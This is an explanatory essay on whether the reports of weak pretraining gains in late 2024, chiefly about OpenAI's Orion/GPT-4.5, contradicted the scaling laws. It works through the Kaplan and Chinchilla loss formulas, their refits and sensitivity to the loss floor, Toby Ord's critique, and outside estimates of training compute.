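# Did the pretraining disappointments of 2024 contradict the scaling laws?

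## The reports of late 2024 and the argument that they contradicted nothing

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that predict text. For years, the companies behind them improved each generation largely by making the models bigger and training them on more text with more computing power. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) credits much of the field's progress before 2024 to this growth. The practice had a quantitative basis: in 2020, OpenAI researchers published formulas, now called scaling laws, that relate a model's error in predicting text to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it.

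In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the next large models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less than the companies hoped. Many readers concluded that the scaling laws had failed. Others replied that the laws had never predicted anything better and that the expectations were wrong. Who is right depends on exactly what the laws predict, and explaining that requires defining a few terms.

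### Pretraining, loss and what comes after

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model processes an enormous body of text split into tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes.

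A model that has read "Late for work, she ran to catch the" might give "bus" a probability of 0.5 and spread the rest over "train", "tram" and other tokens. If the sentence continues with "bus", the model's loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. A better model that gives "bus" 0.6 has a loss of 0.51. If the sentence continued with "goat" instead, with a probability of one in a thousand, the loss would be 6.9. A model's overall loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average over many tokens, and lower is better. Researchers measure it on text they kept out of training and call it test loss. The average includes easy tokens, such as the "for" after "Late", and hard ones, such as those in the next line of a proof.

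Loss cannot fall to zero, because the woman might equally have been running for a train, and no amount of training settles which. The part that no compute removes is the irreducible loss; whatever lies above it is the reducible loss. In its simplest form a scaling law is a formula for the two together:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* the training compute and *E* the irreducible loss, while *A* and α are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. Each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by the same fraction, 10 to the power −α. The formula has no term for exam scores, working code or customer satisfaction.

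Pretraining produces a base model, which the public rarely uses directly. Companies first put it through post-training, which shapes how the model behaves and covers all later training by examples, human preferences or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI post of November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that pretraining creates the capabilities and the later techniques elicit them. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 from the autumn of 2024, are made in post-training, where reinforcement learning teaches them to write out a long chain of thought before answering. According to Mint's *Explained*, a summary of the same post, Pachocki concedes that this kind of thinking greatly raises ability but leaves the measured loss unchanged. Products can therefore improve sharply while the base model stays the same,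 or seem much the same after the base model improves.

### What the staff said and what the articles inferred

The technology news site The Information published the first report, an article by Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati on OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* reproduces its central passages. In May, chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the last flagship. Employees who had since used or tested Orion said it was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One said it was better at language tasks but might not be better at coding. The Obsolete Newsletter, which quotes more of the article, includes its warning that Orion might cost more to run than OpenAI's other recent models.

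The same sources blamed a shortage of good training text, which OpenAI had begun to make up for with synthetic data, or text written by other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reports one employee's worry that Orion might come to resemble the older models whose output it had learned from.

Bloomberg followed within days, in a report by Rachel Metz, Shirin Ghaffary, Dina Bass and Julia Love that NDTV also ran as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*. Two people familiar with Orion said that it had missed the company's desired performance. They said that, as of late summer, it had done poorly on coding questions it had not seen in training, partly because it had too little code to learn from. They did not think it was as big a step as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That is a smaller step than the one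 The Information had used for comparison, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Orion was also unfinished when the article appeared, since OpenAI had completed an initial round of training only in September and post-training was still under way.

Bloomberg reported less about the other two companies. Three people said a coming version of Google's Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, while a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said it was pleased with the progress. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. One person said it scored better than its predecessor, but by less than its size and cost should have produced. Anthropic had removed the words "coming soon" from its website, which a spokesperson attributed to a marketing decision.

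The reporters drew the inferences from this testimony. The Information wrote, with some caution, that improvement in the basic models "appears to be slowing down". Bloomberg went further, writing that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns and that their setbacks challenged a belief in scaling laws under which more computing power, data and size would "inevitably pave the way for greater leaps forward". Bloomberg thus treated the scaling laws as a forecast about the power of AI. Nobody in its report, named or unnamed, gives a figure for any model's loss.

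In the same week, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a rival laboratory, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. "Plateaued" is Reuters' paraphrase. In the direct quotations, Sutskever says that the 2010s were "the age of scaling" and that scaling the right thing now matters more than ever. The Obsolete Newsletter points out that his new company had far less money than its competitors and stood to gain if size mattered less.

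The people who replied had their own interests at stake. Altman wrote "There is no wall", which could be a claim about pretraining or only about progress by any route, including o1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a co-author of the 2020 paper, said on a podcast that the laws were "empirical regularities" and that he would bet on them continuing but wasn't certain they would.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. By then, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*, some in the industry regarded it as a bellwether for scaling pretraining. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) describes it as the company's largest model and a step forward in scaling pretraining. Altman warned on the day of the release that it "won't crush benchmarks", the standard tests companies use to compare their models.

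### The argument in five premises

Newsletter writers, outside researchers and OpenAI staff each made part of the argument that none of this contradicted the scaling laws. The combined argument is as follows.

1. Scaling laws forecast loss, not usefulness.
2. For ten times the training compute, they forecast a small fall in loss.
3. The models that disappointed had about ten times GPT-4's training compute, not a hundred times.
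4. Their loss fell as the laws forecast.
5. A fall of that size brings gains that most users hardly notice.

If all five hold, the staff at OpenAI could be right that Orion was a letdown, and the scaling laws could still be correct.

Premises 1 and 4 are enough to show that the laws held, because the laws concern loss and the loss came out as forecast. The other three premises explain why people were still disappointed. Without premise 4, the argument shows only that the reports are compatible with the laws, which is a much weaker conclusion. Testers' disappointment is evidence about usefulness, so by premise 1 it counts neither for nor against the laws.

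Interconnects' *Scaling realities*, a newsletter post published within days of the reports in November 2024, states Premise 1 clearly. It defines a scaling law as a relation between test loss and training compute, and adds that this loss need not track performance. On this account, scaling was still working technically, while the average user saw slower improvement. The premise is hard to dispute as a definition, but AI companies also talk as if lower loss meant greater ability, so readers who took the laws as a promise of ability did not invent that idea. In a conversation among OpenAI staff that Lockwood transcribes in *GPT-4.5*, one of them says that test loss is predictable and that a lower one means "greater intelligence" in intangible ways.

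For premise 2, the philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that visible progress has required exponentially growing inputs, which in most fields would be a sign that an approach scales badly. In his view, the curves showed from the start that a huge increase in inputs would bring only a small improvement.

Premise 3 rests more on outside estimates and remarks by insiders than on published figures. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* estimates a tenfold increase in compute by assuming five times the parameters and twice the data, and warns of wide error bars. The comparison with a hundredfold increase comes from OpenAI's naming. In Lockwood's transcript, each whole number in the GPT series stands for a hundredfold increase, so a tenfold increase would be half a generation on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, argues in *AI progress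 is about to speed up* that progress since GPT-4 had felt slow mostly because compute had grown slowly.

The best-known proponent of premise 4 in early 2025 was Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked him whether returns were tailing off. Chen said no, "we are seeing the same returns", and explained that OpenAI uses all its earlier models to project what to expect and that GPT-4.5 landed at the next order of magnitude. He was speaking hours before a product launch, and about performance, not loss. Outsiders could not check his claim until OpenAI published loss figures for its base models in November 2026.

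The logarithm helps with the remaining premise, premise 5. Suppose that average loss falls by 0.05. The typical probability of the correct token then rises by about five percent, so "bus" in the earlier sentence would go from 0.50 to about 0.53. If the improvement were spread evenly like this, nobody would notice it in a chat. But the same fall in average loss might come from large improvements on a few hard tokens that the model used to predict very badly. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whose notes appear in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, reported something close to the even improvement. He wrote that "Everything is a little bit better", in ways that were hard to point to. He also recalled struggling to find clear cases in which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5.

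### Two rival readings

The strong reading of the reports is that the scaling law itself broke, meaning that Orion's loss came out above the curve. That would make premise 4 false. Some coverage suggested this reading. The subtitle of *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, refers to scaling laws breaking down, and OODA Loop's *A new AI scaling law shell game?* complains that they "were supposed to be, well, laws".

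There is a respectable case behind the headlines. The scaling laws are curves fitted to past models, and no accepted theory guarantees that they hold for larger ones. According to The Batch, the 2020 study tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and an influential 2022 study tested models of up to 16 billion, well short of the largest models of 2024. The laws also assume enough training data. If good new text was running out, as The Information's sources said, then using extra compute to train on repeated or synthetic text might well have improved models less than the formula predicted. The November post on Interconnects defends scaling but acknowledges that the curves were "starting to bend slightly" before more spending straightened them.

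The Batch reports that Orion matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training and then gained comparatively little. This probably does not favour the strong reading, although it seems to. Under premise 3, a quarter of Orion's run already used two and a half times GPT-4's whole training compute, and with diminishing returns, much of the gain comes early.

On the weak reading, the law held, but each tenfold increase in compute now adds less real ability than earlier increases did. Someone who holds this view can accept premises 1 to 4, and even 5, and object only to the comfort that people draw from them. If small falls in loss once turned a curiosity into a useful assistant, then a small fall that users can barely detect is news, whatever the curve looks like. TechCrunch notes that scaling up had led to massive jumps in every earlier GPT generation. In December 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder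 of Anthropic quoted by Willison (2024), dismissed most talk of a wall but accepted it "in a very narrow sense", in that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had.

Defenders of the five premises answer that the comparison is unfair because the jumps between whole-numbered generations took a hundred times the compute, rather than ten times. According to Mint, Pachocki expects the opposite of the weak reading in the long run. He thinks that as loss nears its unknown floor, smaller gains in prediction will come with larger gains in intelligence.

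## How much lower the loss should be after ten times the compute

Premise 2 is that ten times the training compute should lower the loss only slightly. Two well-known formulas give different sizes for this fall. For a model on GPT-4's scale, the 2020 formula gives 11 percent, and the one that largely replaced it in 2022 gives about 1.5 percent. Both are small compared with a tenfold increase in compute, but a model that matched the 2022 formula exactly would look like a failure to anyone who expected 11 percent.

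### The formula of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained their models on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When they spent each compute budget in the best proportions, and had enough data, the test loss followed a pure power law:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here *C*_c is a constant fitted to the data. Multiplying *C* by ten multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, which is 0.89, so the loss falls by 11 percent. Halving the loss requires multiplying *C* by 2 to the power 1/0.05, or 2 to the power 20, which is a little over a million.

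This formula has no irreducible loss, so taken literally, it implies that the loss falls towards zero as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their data, but wrote that the trend must flatten out eventually. They roughly estimated that it would break down by about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, at a loss of about 1.7, but called these figures highly uncertain. That amount of compute is less than a twentieth of what is estimated for GPT-4.

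### A formula with a floor

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor in. They trained more than 400 models, the smallest with only 70 million parameters, and gave each one between 5 and 500 billion tokens of text. To the final losses they fitted the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is again the irreducible loss. The second term is the penalty for having a model of finite size, and the third is the penalty for having trained it on a finite amount of text. The formula usually goes by the name of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that the team built to test it.

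The paper is best known for its advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by a little over three times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the model. The earlier study had used the same learning-rate schedule for every length of run, which left short runs with a higher loss than they could have reached.

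Their fitted constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the same formula. The original constants fit these points poorly. Members of the original team confirmed that this was because their fitting program had stopped too early. Both sets of constants are below. The original ones are the unrounded values, which Besiroglu and colleagues found in the original paper's source files.

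| Fit | *E* | α | β | *A* | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit of 2024 | 1.8172 | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 482.01 | 2085.43 |
| Original of 2022 | 1.6934 | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 406.4 | 410.7 |

A good reason to prefer the refit is that its optimal ratio, about 20 training tokens per parameter, is consistent with the other two methods in the original paper and with how the team trained Chinchilla. The original constants give a ratio of about 70.

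Even rounding the formula's constants affects the predicted loss. The printed paper gives the exponents as 0.34 and 0.28 and the floor as 1.69. With those values, the formula predicts a loss of 2.002 for GPT-3, compared with 1.976 with the unrounded ones. The difference of 0.026 is nearly as large as the entire drop in loss that the refit predicts from using ten times GPT-4's compute.

### From two exponents to one

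To see what extra compute buys, the formula has to be restated in terms of compute alone. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so *C* = 6*ND*. With the budget fixed, a larger model must therefore train on less text. Replacing *D* with *C*/(6*N*) leaves one free choice, the size of the model:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

The lowest loss is where the slope of this function is zero. Differentiating with respect to *N*, multiplying through by *N* and putting *D* back gives the condition

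$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

In words, at the best split the size penalty and the data penalty stand in a fixed ratio, β to α, whatever the budget. Solving for the two quantities gives

$$N = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

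The size penalty depends on *N* to the power −α, and the data penalty on *D* to the power −β. Putting in these expressions gives both penalties the same power of compute:

$$L(C) = E + K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

*K* combines the constants. This is the simple scaling law from the start, with an exponent we can now calculate. For the refit, γ is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136, or 0.178. That is about half of either original exponent, because ten times the compute allows only about three times the parameters and three times the text. Ten to the power −0.178 is 0.663, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 34 percent and lowers the loss about two-thirds as much as the previous increase did.

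### GPT-3, GPT-4 and ten times GPT-4

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. With the refit's constants, its size penalty is 0.059 and its data penalty is 0.132. Adding the floor of 1.817 gives a loss of 2.009.

The two penalties are badly out of balance. At the best split of compute between model size and data, the size penalty would be slightly larger than the data penalty. GPT-3 was designed according to the older advice and was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. A model of 53 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens would have used the same compute and reached a loss of 1.992. With the best split, about 60 percent of GPT-3's compute would have been enough to match its loss. The waste would have grown in later models if they had kept the older proportions, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress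 in AI* (2025) derives that the saving from the newer proportions follows an approximate power law in compute above roughly 10²³ FLOP.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so this calculation uses a compute-optimal model with GPT-4's estimated training compute, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The equations above give it 445 billion parameters and 7.5 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.043 for limited parameters and 0.041 for limited data, and its predicted loss is 1.901.

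With ten times that compute, the optimal model would have 1.45 trillion parameters and be trained on 23 trillion tokens. The reducible loss would fall from 0.084 to 0.055, and the total loss would be 1.873.

The tenfold step thus lowers the loss by 0.028, which is a third of the reducible loss but only 1.5 percent of the total. The step from GPT-3 lowered it by 0.108, nearly four times as much. The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the actual next token rises by 11 percent in the step from GPT-3 and by 3 percent in the tenfold step.

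The same calculation gives much the same pattern with constants from the original Chinchilla fit or from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which fitted the formula to runs on a different body of web text called C4.

| Constants | Floor *E* | GPT-3 as trained | Optimal at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Optimal at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Share of reducible loss removed by the last step | Share of total loss removed by the last step |
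|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 2.009 | 1.901 | 1.873 | 34% | 1.5% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 1.976 | 1.823 | 1.784 | 30% | 2.1% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.869 | 2.059 | 1.953 | 1.925 | 33% | 1.4% |

In all three rows, the last step lowers the loss by about a quarter as much as the previous step did. Orion was only half a generation in OpenAI's numbering, which explains part of the disappointment. But under the refit, even a full generation, a hundredfold increase in compute, would have lowered the loss by only 0.047, to 1.854. That is less than half the fall from GPT-3's compute to GPT-4's. The 2022 formula implied, before GPT-4 existed, that the generation after it would lower the loss by less than GPT-4's did.

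### How far the answer depends on the floor

The reducible loss at GPT-4's scale is the small difference between the total loss, 1.901, and the floor *E*, 1.817, so a modest error in *E* changes it a great deal. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 for *E*, more than a third of the reducible loss at that scale. As a rough test, we can hold the total loss and the exponent fixed and move *E* by one standard error. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by 0.038 if the floor is lower, or by 0.018 if it is higher, which is between 0.9 and 2 percent of the total.

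The test is rough because the fitted constants depend on each other. A lower floor usually comes with a smaller exponent, since more loss remains to be removed and it must fall more slowly to match the same data. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports two fits to the same training runs. The compute exponent is 0.044 when the fit has no floor and 0.065 when it includes one, which comes out at about 0.99. Exponents from different papers therefore cannot be compared unless the papers treat the floor the same way.

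Kaplan's 2020 formula is the extreme case, with a floor of zero. Lowering the loss by one percent at GPT-4's scale would take 22 percent more compute under this formula, but more than four times the original compute under the refit.

Yet the two formulas agree fairly well in the range where Kaplan and colleagues worked. Under the refit, the percentage fall in total loss depends on how much of the total is still reducible. At around 10²⁰ FLOP that share is 28 percent, and the curve is exactly as steep as Kaplan's. By 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP the share has dropped to 4 percent, and the curve is about one-sixth as steep. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which plots the two laws together, also finds similar slopes in a middle range and a strong divergence above 10²² FLOP. A straight line on a logarithmic chart can describe a gentle curve well over a limited range. *From Approximation to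 Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, therefore calls the law a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

This complicates premise 2. Suppose that a model with ten times GPT-4's compute had a loss 1.5 percent lower. That result would fit the Chinchilla formula but fall short of the larger drop that the 2020 formula, the one OpenAI's researchers made famous, predicted, though Kaplan and colleagues already doubted their formula at that scale. Whether "the scaling laws" held therefore depends on which law is meant.

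Nobody has measured the floor directly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates it from the losses of publicly released base models, measured in bits per byte of text. This unit does not depend on how a model splits text into tokens. The paper uses a working value of 0.593 for the floor, and the best model it measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638. If that floor is right, about 7 percent of the best model's loss was still reducible. That is somewhat more than the refit's 4 percent for GPT-4's compute, but of the same order. The paper also repeats its analysis with the floor set at 0.638, which would mean that none of Kimi-K2-Base's loss was reducible.

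Others doubt that there is much of a floor. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits its runs both with the Chinchilla formula, which gives a substantial floor, and with a rival called Farseer, which gives one near zero. It argues for the second on the grounds that a long enough passage usually occurs only once in a body of text, so only one continuation follows it, and a model that can take in very long passages should face hardly any uncertainty. That conclusion does not seem to follow, because a reader could not necessarily have predicted the one recorded continuation, and test loss is measured on text the model has not seen. Still, the paper shows that "a third of the reducible loss" depends partly on the formula, since another formula would give a different reducible loss for the same training runs.

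### What the worked example cannot show

The figure of 1.901 is not a prediction of GPT-4's loss, because the constants behind it are specific to one laboratory's text and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues had warned that such constants have no fundamental meaning. Text that is easier to predict has a lower floor. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fits a floor of 1.857 to Wikipedia and 1.367 to Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written textbooks and stories. The exponents can also change. Cosmopedia's are 0.471 and 0.874, which combine into a compute exponent of 0.31, so ten times the compute would remove half of the reducible loss instead of a third. The constants also reflect the training methods of 2022, and a laboratory with better methods would reach a given loss with less compute.

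The example also extrapolates the formula far beyond the training runs used to fit it. In the experiments that compared models of different sizes at equal compute, the largest budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-4's estimated compute is nearly 7,000 times that, and ten times GPT-4's compute is nearly 70,000 times. At a much larger scale than those experiments, Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable models, Chinchilla and its predecessor Gopher, both trained with 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP.

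Even much shorter extrapolations can be inaccurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the lower-compute runs in the original data and used it to predict the losses of runs with up to fifty times as much compute. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other sets of constants that fit the same runs at least as well as those found by the standard method. They did this for four collections of runs, including the 240 that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered, and extended the resulting curves to 300 times the largest compute in each. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

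Either factor is larger than the tenfold step in question, so an outsider with the public Chinchilla data could not have told whether Orion's loss was on the curve, even if OpenAI had published the loss in 2024. A laboratory that fits a curve to its own recent models can judge this better, because it doesn't have to extrapolate as far.

The example does establish roughly how far the loss should fall. Under each of the three sets of constants, a model at GPT-4's scale has little reducible loss left, and ten times the compute removes only part of it. Premise 2 is correct for the Chinchilla formula, though the exact percentage is uncertain by a factor of about two, even before considering the problems of extrapolation. It is correct for Kaplan's formula only if an 11 percent fall counts as small.

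### Ord's "The Scaling Paradox"

Toby Ord would call 11 percent very small. His January 2025 essay for Forethought argues that the charts in Kaplan's paper, which many in the industry had taken as a reason to build, show very poor returns. He points out that the lines look steep only because both axes are logarithmic and each chart is cropped so that its line runs from corner to corner. On the compute chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while the compute rises a millionfold.

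To make the exponent easier to grasp, Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Accuracy then grows as the twentieth root of compute, or, turned around,

$$C = k\,a^{20}$$

where *a* is accuracy and *k* a constant. The corresponding powers are 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists generally call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of what is asked, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3. Better algorithms do not rescue the picture, in Ord's view. They cut the compute needed for a given result by about three times a year, which lowers *k* and leaves the power of 20 where it was. He thinks the Chinchilla results make matters worse, because their curve bends away from a straight line even on logarithmic axes. A floor is enough to produce such a bend.

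Ord concludes that the laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling, rather than impressive scaling". His arithmetic is right, and it supports premise 2 more strongly than most defenders of scaling would like. But the number 20 depends on his definition of accuracy, which treats a loss of zero as perfect. If the loss has a floor of 1.8, no amount of compute could halve a loss of 2.0, and the required power is in effect infinite. One could equally define accuracy as one divided by the reducible loss. With the refit, compute then grows as accuracy to the power 5.6, so doubling accuracy takes about 49 times the compute. That is still a large increase, but the industry has made larger ones, since Ord puts the increases from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 70 times each. Each of those steps roughly doubled accuracy as defined by reducible loss, but improved it by less than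 a quarter under Ord's definition. Which description is fairer depends on what a given reduction in loss is worth, and that cannot be determined from the loss alone.

Ord grants in his essay that real-world impact may scale much better than the technical measures do, and gives this as one reason why the laboratories kept spending. If a slightly better model can do far more paid work, then using much more compute to lower the loss slightly may still be a good investment, at least until money, power or data runs out. How value grows with ability is much less clear. A contributor to *the scaling series discussion thread with toby ord* considers the simplest assumption, that a system able to do tasks twice as long is worth exactly twice as much. Under that assumption, more than doubling the compute to double the task length would never be worthwhile. The contributor finds the assumption implausible,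 but asks whether anyone has evidence for a better one.

In at least one clear case, from the Chinchilla paper, a small fall in loss came with a large gain in ability. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute to train a quarter as many parameters on more than four times as much text. The refit puts their losses at 2.000 and 1.974, a fall of 0.026, which is almost exactly the fall it predicts for ten times GPT-4's compute. On MMLU, a test of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 percent and Chinchilla 67.6. On BIG-bench, a collection of more varied tasks, the average rose from 54.4 to 65.1 percent.

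The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, and a slightly different tokenizer and mix of text. On one test set drawn from Wikipedia, the measured loss differed by about 0.08, three times what the refit gives for the pair, although Hoffmann and colleagues caution that Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained some of the test text. The same fall in loss would not necessarily raise exam scores as much for a stronger model, since a model that already answers most of the questions correctly has fewer left to gain. Still, a reader who saw only the change in average loss, a little over one percent, would not have expected a gain of eight or ten points on an exam. The average can hide such gains because two models with the same average loss can have quite different losses on individual tokens, as Hu, Pan and colleagues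 (2026) observe in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*.

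## How much more compute the models used, and what people expected of it

Premise 3 is that the disappointing models had about ten times GPT-4's training compute, not a hundred times. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4 or GPT-4.5 or the amount of text they trained on, as it did for GPT-3, so the premise depends on outside estimates. Estimates for Orion centre on a little over ten times GPT-4's compute, with a plausible range of six to twenty-seven times. A hundred times is implausible because OpenAI did not have enough chips.

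### Counting operations and counting chips

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods for estimating training compute. The first is to count the arithmetic operations. For each token it reads, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about *C* = 6*ND* operations.

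The second method counts the hardware:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50 percent in large training runs, partly because chips have to wait for data from memory or the network. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, since a hardware estimate usually includes a guess at utilisation.

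For GPT-4, unofficial reports supply the inputs for both methods, and the newsletter writer tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, works through each. One set of reports gives GPT-4 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. "Active" matters because GPT-4 is said to use only some of its parameters on any one token, and only those add to the arithmetic. This gives

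$$6 \times (2.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Other reports say that OpenAI used 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for three months at 33 percent utilisation. An A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second, so

$$25{,}000 \times (90 \times 86{,}400) \times (3.12 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.33 \approx 2.0 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Both sets of inputs may come from the same leak, so the close match may not be independent confirmation. The hardware estimate also depends on details that outsiders don't know exactly. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts the run at 90 to 100 days. With that range and a utilisation of 30 to 50 percent, the estimate ranges from 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

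Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of its least certain class of estimates, which may be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction. That range seems too wide for GPT-4. OpenAI staff have said that each whole version number meant about a hundred times more compute, and GPT-3's compute is public, which puts GPT-4 at around 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

No comparable leak gives GPT-4.5's parameters and tokens, but there is some evidence about its hardware. Epoch AI estimated the model's cost from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and another group's estimate. It concluded that OpenAI probably used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, likely from May to September 2024. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, the middle of both ranges gives 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the low ends give 1.2 × 10²⁶ and the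 high ends give 5.7 × 10²⁶. If OpenAI used a less precise number format for part of the run, as it hinted in its launch video, the chips could have done up to twice as many operations.

The table also includes two other very large models from early 2025, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's company xAI and Llama 4 Behemoth from Meta. The figures for GPT-4, Grok 3 and Behemoth are from Epoch AI.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's | Method | Uncertainty |
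|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1/67 | Parameters and tokens | Small, since OpenAI published both |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 | Chips and time | Inputs are leaked; roughly 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ if they are right |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 13 | Chips and time | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶, or 6 to 27 times GPT-4 |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 | Chips and time | Rated "high-precision", but relies partly on statements by xAI and Musk |
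| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 | Parameters and tokens | Preliminary, since Meta was still training the model |

Epoch AI's own list gives a much lower figure for GPT-4.5 of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only three times GPT-4's compute. This figure appears to come from a third method, which infers compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the compute needed to reach GPT-4.5's scores. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

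The lower figure cannot help test premise 3, even if it is accurate. If GPT-4.5 scored worse than a model with its compute should have, this method would underestimate its compute and hide the shortfall. Epoch AI itself advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute.

### Was it ten times?

OpenAI's staff also describe the increase as tenfold. In the company's recorded conversation about GPT-4.5, which Lockwood excerpts, chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian says the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to link several clusters of chips because no single cluster was large enough. Most outside claims of a tenfold increase may come from remarks like this. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, a news summary of the launch, says "possibly 10x more" and bases this on a line from OpenAI about each new order of magnitude of compute.

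The staff may not always have meant raw compute. According to the company blog Timewell, the team's original goal was a model "10x smarter", which could include gains from better methods. But the hardware estimate doesn't depend on what anyone at OpenAI said, and even its low end is six times GPT-4's compute.

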